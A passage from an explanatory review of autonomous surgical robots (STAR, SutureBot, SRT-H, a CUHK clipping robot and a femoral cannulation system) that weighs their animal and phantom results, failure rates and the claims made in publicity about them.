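A surgeon who misplaces the needle pulls it out and tries again, but when STAR misplaced it, the operator had to interrupt the robot, shift the tool by an average of 3.1 mm and restart. This happened 20 times in 118 stitches, so Saeidi and colleagues report that 83% were correct at the first attempt. Twelve of the 20 corrections were at corners. An earlier version of STAR, for open surgery, placed 57.8% of stitches without adjustment.

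### Four pigs and one control

Saeidi and colleagues then used STAR on four live pigs, and a surgeon did the same join by hand on a fifth. They gave the robot less freedom than they had on the phantoms. The operator adjusted its position before the first stitch and had to approve each firing of the needle, and the software offered fewer plans. The whole procedure took about four hours, and STAR's part took about one.

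After a week, the team removed the joined sections of bowel and raised the pressure inside until they leaked. The team went no higher than 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi), about 62 mmHg, to preserve the tissue for examination under a microscope.

| Animal | Stitches | Corrections | Corrections per 100 stitches | Leak pressure (psi) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 24 | 4 | 17 | 0.23 | 60 |
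| STAR 2 | 17 | 7 | 41 | 0.12 | 56 |
| STAR 3 | 24 | 11 | 46 | 1.2 (test limit) | 66 |
| STAR 4 | 21 | 7 | 33 | 1.2 (test limit) | 67 |
| Manual control | 21 | 9 | 43 | 1.2 (test limit) | 26 |

An operator had to correct 29 of STAR's 86 stitches, or 34%, twice the rate on phantoms. Saeidi and colleagues blame several conditions that phantoms do not reproduce well, including tissue too swollen to fit in the jaws and a tool that bent against the opening in the abdomen. The surgeon repositioned the needle for 43% of stitches, but with only one control animal, the difference from STAR's rate could easily be chance.

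In the leak tests, two of STAR's four joins held at the test limit, as the surgeon's did, but the other two leaked at a fifth of that pressure or less. Saeidi and colleagues give an average of 0.69 psi, which doesn't show this split, and conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. Four animals and one control are too few to establish this, or to show that STAR is worse. Channel width and tissue healing were similar in all five pigs.

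Publicity about STAR overstated the results. Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance* quoted Krieger as saying that the robot had operated on four animals with "significantly better results than humans". But the significant differences came from the phantoms, and in the pigs the operator guided the robot through a correction for about a third of the stitches. In their commentary on the study, *Autonomous robotic surgery makes light work of anastomosis*, De Momi and Segato say the study was limited by having a single control and by using phantoms for the comparison, among other things. They add that STAR works only if someone has positioned the tissue correctly within its reach.

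### After STAR

Saeidi and colleagues had already begun to replace the glowing markers, which are hard to get approved for long-term implantation. They trained a network to find the corners of the bowel in ordinary endoscope images. Its average error was 2.6 pixels, against a tolerance of about 11. This was an easy test, because the 25 training images and 25 test images were taken alternately from the same 45-second video of a phantom.

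STAR's developers also wanted a sensor at the tip of the tool. STAR's force sensor sits outside the body, where it measures both the tool's push against the opening in the abdomen and its pull on the bowel, and the software cannot separate the two. A sensor at the tip could measure the force on the tissue and detect whether both layers of bowel are in the jaws before the needle fires.

*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a more recent review, still describes STAR as the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgical assistance. It also links the even spacing to the pig study, but the STAR team could measure spacing only on phantoms, because it can't be measured in an animal after a week of healing. Krieger's group has since moved towards imitation learning, which does not need fluorescent markers or a special suturing tool.

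### Learning a stitch from demonstrations

Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,890 demonstrations on a dVRK for *SutureBot*. A person at the console sewed on a silicone pad while the system recorded the camera images and the movements of both robot arms. There are 628 demonstrations of needle pickup and handover, 310 of the needle throw and pull-through, and 952 of knot-tying.

Of these demonstrations, 454 start from a mistake. Haworth and colleagues ran an early version of the robot to see how it usually failed, then recorded people recovering from those failures. A network trained only on perfect suturing has no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

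In operation, the low-level policy takes the phrase for the current task, the latest images and the target points, and produces a short burst of movement. The results were about the same when a human, rather than the high-level policy, chose the phrases, so the weak point was the movement rather than the choice of task.

### Two dots on the picture

A person marks where the needle should enter and leave the tissue by selecting two points on the endoscope image. The software colours one pixel blue and the other green, and the network learns to aim for them. Haworth and colleagues also tried giving the network the points as separate images, but this worked less well.

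SutureBot measured accuracy using targets marked on the pad in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The light was on while the points were selected, off while the robot sewed, and on again to measure how far the thread had landed from the ink. For π0, a general-purpose VLA, the dots reduced the average error at the entry point from 3.9 mm to 1.0 mm. For a smaller network called the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), the error fell from 3.2 mm to 1.3 mm, but only π0's improvement was statistically significant.

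The exit point was harder to hit. The tissue hides the needle on its way through, and the networks have no memory of earlier images. The needle's entry angle also limits where it can come out.

Haworth and colleagues then compared ACT with three VLAs, π0, GR00T N1 and OpenVLA-OFT, in ten attempts each. The VLAs had learned from large general datasets before training on suturing, whereas ACT learned only from the SutureBot demonstrations. The table splits the throw into driving the needle through and pulling the thread after it.

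| Model | Pickup | Throw | Pull-through | Knot | Whole stitch | Average entry error | Average exit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9/10 | 8/10 | 4/10 | 9/10 | 3/10 | 1.5 mm | 2.6 mm |
| π0 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 | 1.9 mm | 3.2 mm |
| GR00T N1 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 2.3 mm | 2.9 mm |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | none measured | 2.8 mm |

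The smallest network did best. Haworth and colleagues suggest that the dataset is small and uniform enough to suit a small network, and that a surgical robot differs too much from the robots in the VLAs' earlier training for that training to help. Extra training on 20,000 recordings, mostly of gallbladder surgery, did not help π0 either.

ACT also performed poorly when conditions changed. It completed no stitches on wounds of other shapes, under different lighting or after the team swapped the instruments. It had picked up the needle in nine in 10 attempts, but this fell to three in 10 with the new lighting and one in 10 with the swapped instruments.

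### How failures multiply

If the four stages are independent, ACT's chance of completing a whole stitch is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26.

ACT completed three of 10 stitches without help, close to the predicted 26%. For π0, the product is about 6%, so its failure in all 10 attempts is unsurprising.

Pull-through, the weakest stage, limits ACT the most. Even if ACT were perfect at the other three stages, it would complete only 40% of stitches. If pull-through improved to 90% and nothing else changed, ACT would complete 58%.

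The calculation has two weaknesses. Whenever a stage failed, a person reset the robot before the next one, so some attempts at later stages began from a tidier position than the robot would have reached alone. The rates are also very uncertain because each comes from only ten trials. In the separate comparison of target formats, ACT with the same coloured dots succeeded in nine of ten throws and seven of ten pull-throughs. Substituting these two rates raises the product from 26% to 51%.

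A robot is much less likely to complete a task that has more steps. Nelson and colleagues tested GR00T-H on each of the 29 sub-tasks of a stitch in pork belly, and it succeeded 64% of the time on average. They single out ten weak sub-tasks, with success rates from 20% to 80%. Multiplying those ten rates gives about a 0.02% chance of completing a stitch, or one in 4,500, even if the other 19 sub-tasks never fail. A robot could sometimes try again, but only if it detected the failure and had not already damaged the tissue.

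By the same arithmetic, if STAR has an 83% chance of placing each stitch without correction, its chance of completing a 24-stitch join on a phantom unaided is about 1%. STAR finished every join because an operator fixed each bad stitch before the next one. A robot with four stages per stitch would need each stage to work about 99.9% of the time to have a 90% chance of sewing 24 stitches unaided. Demonstrating that rate for a single stage would take roughly 3,000 trials without a failure.

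A surgeon working alongside the robot can also correct small errors. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a surgeon sewed a phantom while a robot running π0 followed the thread, as a human assistant would. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper if necessary. The robot did its part in 23 of 25 stitches, and three of the five rounds of five stitches had no failures.

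### Finding a dropped needle

A dropped needle would normally end an attempt or require a person to step in. Reaching straight for the needle is risky because the gripper can pinch the tissue underneath and the needle may be hidden. In *Reeling It In* (Huang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), the robot instead uses the thread to find the needle.

Software reconstructs the thread and the tissue in 3D from a pair of camera images and estimates how reliable each part of the reconstruction is. It rules out parts of the thread that are too uncertain, too steep or too close to the tissue, and chooses the remaining point with the lowest value of

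0.7 × (length of thread to the needle) − (distance from the tissue).

Suppose one point is 20 mm from the needle and 5 mm above the tissue, and another is 30 mm from the needle and 15 mm above the tissue. The first scores 9 and the second 6, so the robot chooses the second, which is further from the needle but much safer to grip.

The robot then swings the thread upward around the needle's tail, because a straight pull would drag the point across the tissue. Once the needle hangs freely, the two grippers take turns holding the thread and working down it. The hanging thread may still be bent, so the software assumes it lies somewhere within a cone and opens the gripper wide enough to catch it.

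Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials on a dVRK in each of four arrangements. The robot reached the needle in 95% of trials with a short, clear thread, 95% with a longer one, 70% when the thread had loops, and 65% when gauze and pieces of silicone partly covered it. The gripper sometimes caught two strands at once, or the thread snagged on the gauze. The team saw no pinched tissue in the 80 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%.

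The method isn't yet fully automatic, because a person had to put the reconstructed points of the thread in order, from needle to tail. A trial also counted as a success if the gripper came within 10 mm of the needle, so success didn't require holding the needle at the right angle to sew.

Recovering dropped needles would, alone, raise SutureBot's success rate only slightly. Suppose every failed pickup by ACT was a dropped needle, and the robot could recover 65% to 95% of them and continue. Pickup would then succeed at least 96% of the time, but the predicted success rate for a whole stitch would rise only from 26% to 28% or 29%, because most failures come later, when the robot pulls the needle and thread through.

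### What a surgeon can check first

With STAR, the operator can inspect the planned position and spacing of the stitches before anything touches the bowel. At this stage, the operator could spot and easily fix a gap at a corner or a row that starts in the wrong place. The operator's approval may also matter legally if the join later leaks.

But the plan shows only where the stitches should go, not whether the tool will bend or swollen tissue will fit in the jaws. In the pigs, the operator had to correct a third of the stitches after approving the plan. The second approval, just before the needle fired, was more useful because the jaws were already around the tissue, but the operator still had to judge from a flat camera picture whether both layers were inside.

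SutureBot has no such plan. ACT predicts 60 small movements at a time, and the robot carries out 20 of them before the network processes the scene again. At the speed of the recordings, those 20 movements take two-thirds of a second. The rest of the path doesn't exist yet, so nobody can approve it. A surgeon could check the two dots and the phrase for the current task, but would otherwise have to rely on the robot's past performance.

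When Nelson and colleagues later tested ACT on the same suturing task, it completed none of 20 stitches, compared with three of 10 in Haworth and colleagues' test. If its true success rate had not changed, the chance of all three successes falling in the first 10 of the 30 trials would be only about 3%. Nelson and colleagues point to worn instruments and replacement cameras with slightly different optics. They also varied the position of the robot and the pad, which Haworth and colleagues had kept fixed, so the second test may have been harder. Either explanation is a problem for a hospital, where instruments wear out and patients differ.

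GR00T-H performed better under the same conditions, but Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect tearing tissue, a broken instrument or patient movement. STAR's 3 mm threshold for marker movement is crude, but it makes the software request help when the tissue is no longer where the plan assumed.

A surgeon can also check whether the situation resembles a learned robot's training before the robot moves. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports a test of this on four live rabbits. The surgeon positioned the instruments, confirmed that the starting state was within the range of the recorded demonstrations, and only then handed control to a learned policy trained to remove the appendix. The surgeon also told the policy which phase of the task to perform and could take back control at any moment. In three rabbits, the policy grasped the tissue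 and cut it with an electrically heated instrument in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a separate program that enforces the robot's joint limits stopped the arm at the handover, before the policy had touched any tissue.

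## SRT-H: a gallbladder operation step planned in words

SRT-H (Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy) is a gallbladder robot from the group behind SutureBot. It clips and cuts the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it. Kim and colleagues published it in Science Robotics in July 2025. Its high-level policy generates instructions such as "grab gallbladder" or, if the movement goes wrong, "move right arm to the right", and its low-level policy carries them out. A surgeon can also give the instructions by voice, in place of the high-level policy.

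SRT-H builds on the Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT) from 2024, which learned to handle a needle, lift tissue and suture. Each task took only a few seconds, according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025). SRT predicts how far the gripper should move from its current position, so it does not need exact coordinates from a robot whose cables stretch. Nelson and colleagues later used the same approach in GR00T-H. SRT-H keeps this method but has to link many tasks over several minutes and recover when one goes wrong.

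### Seventeen tasks, nine of them on tissue

In an interview for Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Krieger divided gallbladder removal into three parts: separating the organ from the liver, clipping and cutting the duct and artery, and taking the organ out. SRT-H does only the clipping and cutting.

The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls, which spreads the two tubes apart. It puts three clips on the left tube, usually the duct, and cuts between them so that both cut ends stay closed. It then does the same to the right tube, usually the artery. After each clip and each cut, the instrument returns to a home position, where a person loads another clip or changes the tool. This gives 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to home.

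People also prepare the organ beforehand. For the training recordings in *ImitateCholec*, Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) cleared the tissue around the duct and artery until both tubes were plainly visible, which surgeons call the critical view of safety. Without this view, surgeons can mistake the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct and cut it, one of the most serious errors in this operation. A third robot arm held the organ almost upright, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. The team excluded about 10% of organs because the tubes crossed or the artery branched.

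### A new phrase every three seconds

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the SRT-H paper, the high-level policy processes the five most recent endoscope frames every three seconds and produces a task phrase, a corrective phrase and a flag. If the flag is on, the low-level policy receives the corrective phrase, and the robot makes the correction before continuing with the task. Otherwise, it receives the task phrase and the robot continues.

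The low-level policy combines the phrase with the current images from the endoscope and two small cameras mounted on the instruments. As in SutureBot, the robot carries out only the first part of each prediction, here up to a second of movement, before the policy predicts again. Each phrase therefore guides several consecutive movements.

If the clip applier overshoots the left tube, the high-level policy turns the flag on at the next decision and issues a phrase such as "move the right gripper away from me". If new frames three seconds later show the applier in front of the tube again, the policy turns the flag off and the robot resumes clipping. A video on Kim and colleagues' project page shows the robot recovering from an overshoot this way.

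The corrective phrases specify an arm and a direction but no distance. SRT-H's low-level policy determines the distance from the images, whereas SuFIA's user had to specify it in millimetres. If the first correction isn't enough, another can follow.

### Mistakes recorded on purpose

Sources differ slightly on the amount of training data. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives about 17 hours and 16,000 labelled sequences from 34 pig organs. Hansen and colleagues, who released the recordings, report about 20 hours and more than 18,000 demonstrations, also from 34 organs. Both totals work out to roughly 1,000 demonstrations per task.

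Hansen and colleagues say that two non-clinical research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, made the recordings the robot learned from. The Robot Report, which follows the university's announcement, wrongly says that the robot learned from videos of university surgeons. The robot therefore learned a careful laboratory version of the task from people who had never had to do it on a patient.

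As with SutureBot, some demonstrations begin from a deliberate mistake. The research assistants put an instrument in a bad position, such as beside the tube instead of around it, and recorded the recovery. Kim and colleagues trained the system with the correction flag on for these recordings and off for the ordinary ones. They also fine-tuned the high-level policy with DAgger, a method in which people supply the right answers for situations the robot itself gets into and add these cases to the training data.

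Krieger told Science Friday that anticipating the robot's mistakes was probably the most complex part of the work. The need to anticipate them also limits which mistakes the robot can recover from. The training data include many demonstrations for a clip applier slightly to one side of the tube, but may include none for a clip that slides off after the cut.

Hansen and colleagues needed many repetitions from each organ, so in most demonstrations they used clips with disabled latches that did not lock, or placed the scissors around the tube without fully closing them. Only the last repetition of each task used a working clip or made a cut. For the other cutting demonstrations, the team later edited the recorded jaw angles to show the scissors closing. The low-level policy could learn the closing movement from the edited angles, but its training data included few images of tissue being cut.

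### What a readable phrase reveals

A supervising surgeon can use the phrase to catch a wrong decision early. If the screen shows "cut left tube" when the tube has only two clips, the surgeon can stop the robot before the scissors reach it. A single network that turns images directly into movement gives no such warning. After an injury, investigators could also use a log of the phrases to see whether the robot had chosen the wrong task or performed the right one badly.

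The robot's movement may not match the phrase. In another of Kim and colleagues' videos, the clip applier closes in on both tubes when it should clip only one. A supervisor who read "first clip on left tube" at that moment would have seen nothing wrong with the plan. The high-level policy corrected the robot, but only because the error was visible in the endoscope image.

The mismatch is possible because the low-level policy learned the connection between words and movements from examples. In the ordinary demonstrations, the phrase always matches the image. "Cut left tube", for instance, appears only with a left tube that has three clips on it. A network could learn to rely mostly on the image and still do well whenever the high-level policy picks the right phrase. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to show it the same scene with different phrases and see whether the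 movement changes.

Camera control comes closer to such a test. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the scene alone does not always show which view the surgeon wants. They trained their network on 235 demonstrations of six camera behaviours. On a phantom, it succeeded in every trial of focusing and giving an overview, and it found or followed an instrument's tip in 80% of trials. The results are preliminary, but a network that ignored the request could hardly have achieved them.

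"Left tube" describes a position in the image, so it may not identify the anatomy. If a person has exposed the wrong duct, the robot can clip and cut the left tube exactly as instructed and still cause a serious injury.

The high-level policy is also only a partial check on the low-level policy, because both depend on the endoscope. If blood covers the lens, the phrase and the movement may both be wrong. The low-level policy also receives images from the wrist cameras, but the high-level policy does not.

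### Speaking to the robot

According to The Robot Report, SRT-H responds to spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head" and corrections such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". The surgeon's phrase replaces the high-level policy's phrase, and the low-level policy handles it the same way. This requires much less of the surgeon than SuFIA does, because someone watching the screen can see that the gripper is too far to the right without knowing its coordinates.

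The robot's vocabulary is small, however, because it trained on only 17 tasks and 18 kinds of corrective movement. The low-level policy uses a language network to convert each phrase into numbers, so a close variant of a familiar phrase may work. A warning such as "Careful, that looks like the main bile duct" has no matching demonstration, so the surgeon cannot know what movement it would produce. A stop command should therefore go directly to the robot's controller, bypassing the learned policies.

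Spoken corrections also take time, because the surgeon has to notice the problem and say the phrase, software has to recognize it, and the robot may first finish a burst of movement lasting up to a second. That is fast enough to redirect a clip applier as it approaches the tube, but probably too slow to stop scissors that have begun to close. For that, the surgeon would need a pedal or a button. Krieger says a surgeon could always stop the robot and take over. Nobody had to do so in the main trials, so they provide no evidence of how quickly or safely a takeover would work.

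### Eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not used in its training. It completed all 17 tasks on each one. People loaded clips and changed instruments but did not correct the robot.

Eight trials leave a wide range of possible success rates. By the exact method used for SuFIA's results, the lower end of the 95% interval, p, is about 63%:

p^8 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.63.

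A robot that fails on more than a third of gallbladders could therefore have produced this result with some luck. Such a robot could still have a 97.3% chance of success at each of the 17 tasks, because with independent failures it would complete only about 63% of operations (0.973^17). To raise the lower end of the interval to 99%, SRT-H would need 368 successful operations in a row.

The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, or roughly 48 times in total, according to the news site ZME Science. If most of these corrections dealt with real errors, a robot that could not recover from them would almost never have finished an operation. All of the corrections eventually worked, but a sample this small is still compatible with a failure rate of about 7% per correction.

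Most mistakes in choosing phrases involved corrections. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy predicted the right task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but picked the right corrective movement only 70% of the time. The policy makes a decision every three seconds, or 100 in a five-minute operation. About three of those would name the wrong task and five would have the wrong flag. Most such errors do little harm because another decision soon follows, but one made as the scissors close around a tube could be irreversible.

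Kim and colleagues also tested four versions of SRT-H, each with one part removed. The first had no corrective phrases, the second no wrist cameras, and the third no DAgger fine-tuning. The fourth replaced the two-level structure with a single network that turned images into movements. The researchers compared success, duration and recovery from poor positions, and concluded that the two-level structure made the robot better at recovering.

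This supports dividing the system into two policies more than it supports using words. With 17 tasks and 18 corrections, the high-level policy could send a number from 1 to 35 instead, and the robot might perform just as well. The reason to use words is that a surgeon can read and say them.

### One surgeon for comparison

In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, SRT-H took nearly 41% longer. Part of the difference was deliberate. Krieger says the team ran the robot slowly to give people time to intervene. The robot's instruments travelled a shorter distance and moved more smoothly than the surgeon's.

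For this comparison, the researchers altered the instruments to mimic clipping and cutting without doing either, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. The surgeon and the robot could then work on the same organs. This makes the comparison of their movements fairer, but it rules out comparing surgical results, such as how well the clips held or how clean the cuts were.

The university announced that the results were comparable with those of an expert surgeon. Krieger was more careful in the interview, saying that the team had not thoroughly compared the robot with experts and had only "some early indication" that it was getting close. Smooth, short movements are a reasonable sign of skill, but a patient would care more about whether the duct leaked.

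### Organs without a body

SRT-H operated on gallbladders and livers from dead pigs, though The Robot Report also wrote that it had operated on "a lifelike patient". The organs vary between animals, but they do not bleed or move with breathing. If the robot placed a clip badly on a living patient's artery, bleeding could hide both tubes, and the robot would need to find them again before it could correct anything.

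The robot still worked when Kim and colleagues moved the starting position and added red dye to imitate blood, an appearance absent from the training data. The dye changed the colour of the scene, but it did not test how the robot deals with blood that keeps flowing, pools over the tubes or needs suction.

Another obstacle is that the wrist cameras are too bulky for the small openings of laparoscopic surgery, as ZME Science notes. Without them, the low-level policy would lose its close view of the tube between the jaws, where depth is hard to judge from the endoscope. The team is also exploring uncertainty estimates that would flag when the robot's actions may be unreliable. Such a flag could prompt a handback, but the eight main trials did not test one.

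In July 2025, Krieger said the next step was to repeat the procedure in live pigs. A result from another group suggests that success on removed organs may not carry over to live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, training the appendix policy on removed tissue first did not change any of its decisions in live rabbits.

### When the instruction changes

A VLA could in principle replace both of SRT-H's policies and accept a much wider range of commands. SurgVLA-Bench, the simulated test by Sun and colleagues from June 2026, shows how far general-purpose VLAs are from doing so. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, the first of which has a single object in the scene. The second level adds similar objects or several possible targets, so the model has to use the instruction to choose. The third requires several actions in sequence. Sun and colleagues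 trained each model separately for each level.

| Level | Task | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up gauze | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
| 1 | Pick up a needle | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | Touch tissue to cauterize it | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Pick up gauze among other objects | 8% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| 2 | Pick up a needle among other objects | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
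| 2 | Clip the designated part of a vessel | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | Pick up an object and place it | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | Put gauze on a bleeding site | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model did well on every task, and most did well on only one or two. OpenVLA did well when it had to find a place on an organ but often failed to close the gripper on gauze. The π models had the opposite pattern. The last task is the closest to a useful surgical action, and the four models completed it once in 200 trials.

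SmolVLA's results show that training a model on several tasks can make it worse at one of them. When Sun and colleagues trained it only to pick up gauze, it succeeded in 82% of trials. When they trained it on all three tasks at the first level, it still reached the gauze but never closed the gripper properly. The tasks interfered with each other even though each had its own instruction.

π0.5 grasped gauze less often when "lift" replaced "pick up". Rewording made little difference to OpenVLA, which even became somewhat better at picking up gauze. π0.5's success rate also fell when the researchers expanded the training instructions to more detailed phrases such as "pick up the gauze, not the needle".

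A surgeon who sees the robot heading for the wrong vessel will naturally say something like "not that one, the one behind it". If the extra detail makes the model less reliable, the correction may cause another mistake. SRT-H mostly avoids this problem by using a short list of fixed phrases, but the surgeon then has to know the list.

The amount of data probably explains part of the gap between SRT-H and these models. Sun and colleagues collected just over 800 demonstrations for eight tasks, or about 100 each, compared with roughly 1,000 per task for SRT-H. General-purpose VLAs might perform better with more surgical training.

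### More data and weaker labels

Nelson and colleagues tested whether a much larger surgical dataset helps. Their recordings come from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. GR00T-H, which was trained on the real surgical part of this data, handled unfamiliar conditions better than the models they compared it with. On a suturing pad with a new wound shape and different lighting, it completed an average of 54% of sub-tasks, compared with 30% for the same VLA without the extra surgical training and 5% for ACT. GR00T-H also needed fewer suturing demonstrations. With a third of them, it averaged about 47%, close to ACT's 50% with all of them.

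Larger datasets do not automatically supply the phrases that a system like SRT-H needs. Hansen and colleagues recorded each of the 17 tasks separately, so the folder name served as the label. In a real operation the tasks run together, and someone has to decide where each begins and ends. Nelson and colleagues labelled 500 minutes of gallbladder operations by hand, then trained a network to label the full 80 hours. On recordings set aside for testing, the network identified the phase correctly about 65% of the time and the surgeon's gesture 56% of the time. A high-level policy trained on such labels would learn many wrong phrases.

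Most of the recordings also show successful work. SRT-H depended on demonstrations that began from a mistake, and a surgeon in a hospital will not misplace a clip on purpose to create more. Nelson and colleagues want future datasets to include failures, partly because of another model they trained, Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, which predicts the video that would result from a given series of robot movements. Researchers could use it to test a policy before they put the robot near tissue. So far, the team has mainly measured how closely its images match real video, which does not establish that an instrument is in the right place or that the tissue responds realistically.

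Ordinary surgical video is far more plentiful, but it does not record how the robot's arms moved. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project from Krieger's group and the chip company Nvidia, estimates the movement from the video. Its software adjusts a computer model of the instrument until the model's image matches each video frame. The estimated positions were wrong by an average of 6.3 mm for a needle gripper and 9.5 mm for scissors, which would be far too much for placing a clip. But the policy learns from the change in position between frames, so a constant error cancels out.

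Chen and colleagues combined these videos with accurate recordings from phantoms and gave the videos half as much weight in training. They tested three networks, ACT, π0 and GR00T-H, on picking up a needle and cutting an already clipped tube. Policies trained only on phantoms tended to fail when the background changed to real tissue, and adding the videos substantially improved all three networks. The cutting tests included gallbladders whose duct and artery had switched sides or were not fully exposed. These are closer to the cases Hansen and colleagues left out.

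The needle videos came mainly from two collections of da Vinci recordings, but the "surgical videos" for the cutting task were the *ImitateCholec* recordings without the robot's measured movements. The improvement on gallbladders therefore came from video that the same laboratory had recorded under controlled conditions on removed pig organs. It is not yet known whether video of gallbladder operations on patients, with smoke, bleeding and a moving camera, would help as much.

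## Work on vessels in live animals and through catheters

A vessel in a living body moves with the pulse, bleeds if an instrument damages it, and can collapse if the body loses too much blood. SRT-H was tested on gallbladders from dead pigs, so it faced none of these problems, and STAR's suturing in live pigs was on bowel, not vessels. Catheters add another difficulty because the doctor can follow the instrument inside the vessel only by x-ray.

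### Clipping a vessel in a live pig

A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained the Sentire, a robot made by Cornerstone Robotics, to do three jobs that a human assistant often does in keyhole surgery: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and clipping blood vessels. They published the work in Science Robotics in 2025 as *Surgical Embodied Intelligence for Generalized Task Autonomy in Laparoscopic Robot-assisted Surgery*. According to MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery*, the team tested the robot on a pig stomach removed from the body with two arteries preserved, and then on one live pig of about 30 kg.

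The robot learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out movements and gradually favours those that earn a reward. It practised in SurRoL, the team's simulator, and the team then transferred the learned policy to the real robot without further training. Such a transfer is difficult because a simulated stomach does not look much like a real one. In the system described in CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation*, vision software interprets the endoscope image, and a second network converts the result into physical quantities that mean the same thing in the simulator and in the pig. The policy uses these quantities to choose a movement. A conventional controller then guides the instrument, correcting its path from the camera images as it moves.

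Checking the image continuously matters most in a living animal, because it lets the controller follow a moving artery as long as the camera can see it. SuFIA, by contrast, relied on coordinates measured earlier. The endoscope is the system's only sensor, so if blood covered the lens, the robot would have no other sensor to rely on. The image also doesn't directly show how hard the gripper is pulling. CUHK and Cornerstone present the single sensor as an advantage because a hospital would not need extra equipment.

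In their 2026 review, Yang and colleagues consider the reliance on endoscope video a major obstacle to handling soft tissue safely. They expect autonomy to come first in well-defined tasks such as holding the camera steady. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, breathing and the nearness of the great vessels will probably delay autonomy further in the chest.

CUHK (2025) announced that the robot had completed all three tasks in the live animal despite changes in lighting and tissue appearance. Neither the university nor the company reported how many attempts the robot made, how many succeeded, or how often a person stepped in. The company mentioned a "supervised autonomy safety mode" but didn't explain what the supervisor could do or say whether the clips stopped the blood flow. The announcements therefore show only that the robot can do each task at least once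 in a living pig.

The publicity overstated the work by calling it "clinical validation", which normally means a test in patients, when no patients were involved. CUHK's claim to a world first depends on the word "multi-task", since STAR had already operated on live pigs.

Neither announcement mentions typed or spoken commands. In a CUHK article from December 2025, Yip Hon-chi, the surgeon who oversaw the animal test, said the robot could serve as a "third hand". Surgeons usually direct an assistant's hands by talking, so they would need some way to tell a robot in this role which vessel they mean.

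### Finding a vessel in a pig in shock

People who are bleeding heavily need fluid quickly, and clinicians can deliver it through the large vessels in the groin. Reaching these vessels with a needle, the first step of cannulation, requires ultrasound skills that ambulance crews often lack. Zevallos, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Cannulation of Femoral Vessels in a Porcine Shock Model*, automated most of the work and tested it on two pigs that had lost a lot of blood.

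The team cut the liver of an anaesthetized pig and let it bleed until the average arterial pressure fell below 40 mmHg. They closed the abdomen and waited for the pressure to reach 10 mmHg before starting the robot. The animals that supplied the ultrasound images for training had a pressure of about 65 mmHg.

A depth camera first scans the skin of the leg. The user marks one point near the hip and another towards the knee to guide a closer scan, then four more points around the area to search. The robot does the rest by itself until the needle enters a vessel, and it takes no written or spoken commands.

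The robot sweeps an ultrasound probe over the area in overlapping strips, adjusting to the force of the skin against the probe. A network outlines the vessels in each ultrasound image, and the software matches each new outline with earlier ones by how much they overlap. It uses the probe's position for each image to place the outlines in three dimensions, then fits a smooth curve through their centres. Overlapping strips record the same stretch of vessel more than once, so the software orders the outlines by their position along the vessel and merges duplicate curves.

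It then considers insertion points 1 cm apart and discards those the needle cannot reach or where the vessel's radius is unsuitable. The robot starts at the end nearest the knee and works towards the hip, because an injured artery tightens to limit bleeding, mainly on the side further from the heart. If the first attempt fails, the next point up the leg should still be open.

Detecting the puncture is harder in shock. Doctors usually know they have entered an artery because blood spurts back through the needle, but a pressure of 8 mmHg hardly pushes it at all. Zevallos and colleagues added a small pump that applies suction of 50 mmHg once the needle is under the skin. The difference between the vessel and the needle is then

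8 − (−50) = 58 mmHg,

and the pump supplies nearly all of it. The robot registers a puncture from the change in pressure and the blood drawn back. A person then pushes a guide-wire, a thin wire that keeps the route open, through the needle and into the vessel.

| | Arterial pressure | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pig | 8 mmHg | 6 | 3 (two in the artery, one in the vein) |
| Second pig | 2 mmHg | 2 | 1 (in the artery) |

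Four of eight attempts succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 84% for the success rate. The real uncertainty is greater because several attempts took place in the same groin and so were not independent.

In the second pig, the software did not find the vein, and the robot did not try to enter it. This kind of failure is fairly safe because it delays the procedure but leaves the vessel intact. A misplaced needle can damage the vessel, and Zevallos and colleagues do not report whether the four failed attempts caused such damage.

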